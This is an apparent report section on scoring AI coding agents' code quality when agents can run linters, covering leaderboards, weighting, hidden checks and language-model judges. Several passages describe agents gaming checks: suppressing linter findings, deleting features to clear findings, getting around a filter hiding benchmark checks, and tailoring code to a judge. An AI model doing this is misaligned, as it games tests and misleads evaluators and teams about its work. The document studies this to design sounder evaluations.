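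People do most of the later work on agent-written code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) examined 1,543 later commits to files that AI agents had created, and attributed 83% to people and 17% to agents. The study identified agents by their account names, so some of the "human" commits may contain agent-written code.

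## How to score code whose author could run the checks

If an agent could run a linter while it worked, an evaluation should require a clean linter report and award points only for properties the agent could not check. Many published comparisons of models instead count static analysis findings, which made sense when the models could not run the analysis tools themselves.

### Static-analysis leaderboards

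A typical example is *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), which compared five models on 4,442 Java tasks. Each model got one prompt per task, and SonarQube then scanned the results with about 550 default rules.

| Model | Tests passed | Issues per 1,000 lines | Issues per passing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 19.5 | 2.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 22.8 | 2.04 |
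| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 26.1 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 26.2 | 1.89 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 32.5 | 1.45 |

The two counts rank the models in nearly opposite orders, largely because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as much code as OpenCoder-8B for the same tasks. The figures in the last column are less precise than they look, because each is the number of issues in all the code divided by an estimated number of working solutions. That estimate comes from tests that covered only two of the three sources of tasks.

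More than 90% of the issues in most models' code were code smells. Unused or redundant code made up 15% to 43% of these, depending on the model, and excessive complexity only 3% to 8%. A low count is therefore weak evidence of good structure.

Sonar's leaderboard works in much the same way. Sonar says it scores correctness, complexity, security, reliability and maintainability. Only about 560 of the roughly 4,460 Java tasks count towards correctness, so most of the code behind the quality scores may not work. Rankings also depend on the type of finding. In Sonar's *New data on code quality*, GPT-5.1 High had the most general code smells of five models (4,426 per million lines) but the fewest breaches of good design practice (1,840). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 2,551 general smells and 4,316 design breaches.

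*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) uses SonarQube to compare GPT-4o's Python code with human solutions. Further training on sample solutions reduced the share of serious findings in GPT-4o's code. But this version solved only 47% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 86% for a version given sample solutions in its prompt.

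### When the agent can run the same tool

None of these models could run SonarQube, so the findings showed how each one writes code when nobody corrects it. In March 2026, Sonar began offering its analysis to coding agents as they work (Sarkar, 2026, *Verify AI code as it is generated*). According to a Sonar guide, the service uses the same rules and settings as the project's automatic checks. The agent can fix the problems the service finds and check again before anyone else sees the code.

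An agent that can run the checks sees the same findings that an evaluator would count. A low count may mean that the model writes clean code, that it made many mistakes and repaired them, or that it suppressed the findings. Agents all score the same if they keep going until the report is clean, but if some stop earlier, the count may mostly reflect their budgets. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies to benchmarks in general.

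### A scoring example

Suppose two agents each score 100 on linting because their finished code has no linter findings. On a measure of structure withheld from both agents, agent A scores 80 and agent B scores 40. An evaluator could combine each agent's linting and structure scores, with 40% of the weight on linting, or could require a clean linter report and then score only structure.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
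|---|---|---|---|
| Linter score | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Structure score | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Weighted total | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = 88 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64 | 24 |
| Structure score, with linting as a condition | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The weighted total still ranks the agents correctly, but both get 40 points for something that does not distinguish them. This matters most if there is a pass mark. A team that accepts any agent with a total of at least 60 points would accept agent B, whose structure score is only 40.

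Requiring code to pass the checks before scoring its structure can be too harsh, because a single trivial finding makes it fail. An evaluator can soften this requirement by allowing another repair attempt, as Wynter did. The evaluator should also report how often each agent passed, and compare structure only on tasks where both did. Otherwise, an agent that fails all the difficult tasks will have its code's structure scored only on easy ones.

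Code should also have to work before its structure earns any points. Under a weighted total, code that does not work could still earn points for being simple. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), the model with the best structural score, Stable-Code-Instruct-3B, was also the worst at writing code that worked. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.075) between correctness and a combined quality score in 340 short C# solutions by four models.

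### Three kinds of property

To apply this method, an evaluator has to decide which properties of the code are conditions and which earn points. That depends on what the agent could check:

| Kind of property | Who or what can check it | Examples from the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-verified | The agent, with a tool, while it works | Unused imports, type errors, the project's own tests |
| Checkable but withheld | A program that the agent cannot see or run | Hidden tests, a search for copies of `first_heavy`, a private rule about imports between folders |
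| Judged by readers | A person or a language model that reads the code | Whether `price_order` is a meaningful part of `checkout`, whether a suppression was justified |

Whether a property is withheld or tool-verified can change. Function complexity is withheld if only the evaluator measures it, but it becomes tool-verified once the project enables the lint rule C901. An agent with a command line and internet access can also install any public tool, including a clone detector, so an evaluator who wants to withhold a measure has to keep the particular checks private as well as leaving the tool out of the agent's instructions.

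Hidden checks also need technical protection, since agents got around the file filter that Chapados and colleagues used on Commit0. Operating-system isolation of the hidden files blocked every attempt on the two benchmarks that used it.

### An evaluation procedure

The following procedure puts these ideas together:

1. Record which tools the agent could use, which settings it could change, and which commands it ran. Without this record, nobody can tell which properties were tool-verified. The record should include version numbers, since default rules can change between releases, as Ruff's did.

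2. Sort the properties into the three kinds before looking at any results. An evaluator who sorts them afterwards might favour an agent by choosing which measures count.

3. Treat the tool-verified properties as conditions, for the reasons in the scoring example.

4. Scan the finished code again with the original settings and with suppressions ignored. A reader should then look at any findings that the agent had hidden, because some suppressions are justified.

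5. Confirm that the requested feature still works, since deleting it can also clear a finding. In the runs with checker findings, Wynter's first round of scoring, before anyone built the projects, gave success rates of 100% for Fable and 86% for Haiku, compared with 93% and 69% in the end.

6. Score the code with measures of a different kind from the feedback. If the agent received complexity reports, a second complexity formula is a poor choice, because splitting functions tends to improve both. Duplication, coupling and the total number of decision points are better. Recalculating complexity with the split functions put back together also helps. Hagatulah and colleagues, who used one score for both purposes, describe their result only as an improvement under CodeScene's rules.

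7. If the aim is to find out whether a tool helps, include a reminder control, so that the effect of repeated advice does not count as an effect of the tool. A further group could get the numerical limit without the measurements.

8. Ask for further changes to the finished code, and record whether they succeed and what they cost. This measures maintainability directly, whereas most studies infer it from properties of the code, according to *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier research. The versions under comparison should behave identically at the start, so that inherited bugs do not look like the effects of poor structure.

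An evaluator should also not treat several tasks from one project as independent evidence. When Chapados and colleagues treated every SWE-EVO update as independent, seven of their eight estimates of the effect on erosion were statistically significant, but only four were when they grouped the updates by project.

Researchers have tried most of these steps, but nobody seems to have combined all eight:

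| Step | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|
| 1. Record tools and settings | Partly tried. Wynter made the rule files read-only, but several benchmarks did not record whether agents ran a linter |
| 2. Sort properties by what the agent could check | Proposed |
| 3. Use conditions | Tried, for example in FrontierCode 2.0 |
| 4. Scan again with suppressions ignored | Proposed, though Ruff already has an option for it |
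| 5. Confirm that the feature survives | Tried by Wynter |
| 6. Use a different kind of measure | Tried by Chapados and colleagues and by Kadam |
| 7. Include a reminder control | Tried by Chapados and colleagues. The group that gets only the limit is a proposal |
| 8. Ask for later changes | Tried in separate experiments, such as the paired tasks of Patel and colleagues |

For the last step, Chapados and colleagues propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests. It would compare the correctness and cost of changes to code that agents wrote with and without complexity feedback.

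### The model alone and the model with its tools

An evaluation can measure a model alone or with its tools, and the two need different scores. Suppose one model leaves 20 linter findings in a program when it works without a linter, and another leaves 5. With a linter, both leave none. The second model writes cleaner code without a linter, but a team that always gives its agents one will get equally clean reports from both. The only remaining difference may be the extra repairs the first model has to make.

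To compare models, an evaluator should run them all in the same simple agent, as one SWE-bench leaderboard, "Bash Only", does (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A count of static-analysis findings is still informative for this comparison if the models cannot run the analyser. If they have a command line, the evaluator needs to remove the analyser and prevent them from installing it.

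To compare complete systems, the evaluator should test each combination of model and agent that a team might use. The Kotlin benchmark ranks such combinations. In November 2026, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 solved the most tasks, 75.3%, at $0.84 per task. Another agent, Junie, used both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna and solved 69.7% at $0.35 per task.

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested several models both ways. Their benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks, and a solution passes only if it preserves the program's behaviour and meets every essential criterion in an expert-written list.

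| Model | Refactoring tasks solved, maker's own agent | Refactoring tasks solved, same simple agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 34.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored almost equally in the same agent, but Opus did slightly better when each used its maker's agent. That lead could be due to chance, since each result comes from three attempts at 70 tasks. The scoring criteria made a larger difference. If passing the tests had been enough, every model would have solved 60% to 80% of the tasks. In one task, for example, the agent had to replace two functions with a new one and remove the old code, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function and left the old ones in place.

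When a score is meant to evaluate the complete system, the agent deserves credit for properties it verified with tools. The team receives the finished code, and an unused import that the agent removed does no more harm than one it never wrote. Using a tool well is also a skill, since Fable produced working repairs much more often than Haiku when both had findings from the same checker.

The best way to give this credit is to report how often each agent meets the conditions, and at what cost, next to its structure score. An agent that often leaves linter findings or breaks the program will then look worse, but always clearing the linter won't make up for poor structure.

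### Language models as judges of code quality

Some properties of code can be judged only by reading it. People are too slow and expensive to read every solution in a large benchmark, so many evaluations use a language model as the judge. The model's answers match people's fairly well on specific yes-or-no questions but much less well on general questions about quality.

Raghavendra and colleagues compared three judges with people on 200 decisions about whether a solution met a criterion. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.78 and 0.88 for the three judges. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a judge deciding whether code broke explicit requirements matched the majority of human experts 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found almost the same agreement on whether a developer's later edit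 addressed a review comment.

Judges do worse at predicting which code a developer will prefer. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, gave 13 judges pairs of AI-written suggestions from which a developer had already chosen one. The best judge agreed with the developer 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the type of task, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures leave out cases where the judge changed its answer when the order of the suggestions was swapped. Counting those cases as errors reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on code completion from 68% to 56%. When human annotators judged 30 examples per type of task, the majority agreed with the developer in 67% to 83% of cases. The judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may do better.

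People also disagree about how readable code is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the ratings that nine computer science students gave to 124 pieces of Java code. The students' agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To compare the AI judge with people fairly, the researchers measured how well each student agreed with the median of the others. The judge did worse than the students. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better across this and two other tasks.

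This kind of comparison matters because studies often test a judge against the average of several people's ratings. *ProjDevBench*, for example, reports a strong correlation between its judge's quality scores and such averages. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between people, so this correlation does not show how the judge compares with an individual reviewer.

An evaluator can get more reliable judgements by replacing a broad question with specific criteria. For the online shop, "Is this code maintainable?" could become "Does the new code call `first_heavy` instead of repeating its logic?" The judge also needs access to the rest of the project, because the changed lines alone do not show that `first_heavy` exists. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent explores the project and writes the criteria before anyone judges a solution.

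Reviews that use specific criteria can still miss problems. Zhang and colleagues report that repeated reviews of the same 50 pull requests kept finding real issues that earlier reviews had missed. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that judges' decisions also depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt, so an evaluator should keep all three the same for every agent. Including some human-written code without telling the judge who wrote it shows how strict the judge is, as it did for METR's maintainers.

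If an agent can consult the judge while working, it could revise its code until the judge approves, just as it does with a linter. The judge's approval then also becomes a tool-verified property. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may learn to satisfy the wording of their benchmark's criteria, and ask developers to use the benchmark only to measure progress. If an agent has had access to the judge, the evaluator needs a different judge, or human reviewers, for the final score.
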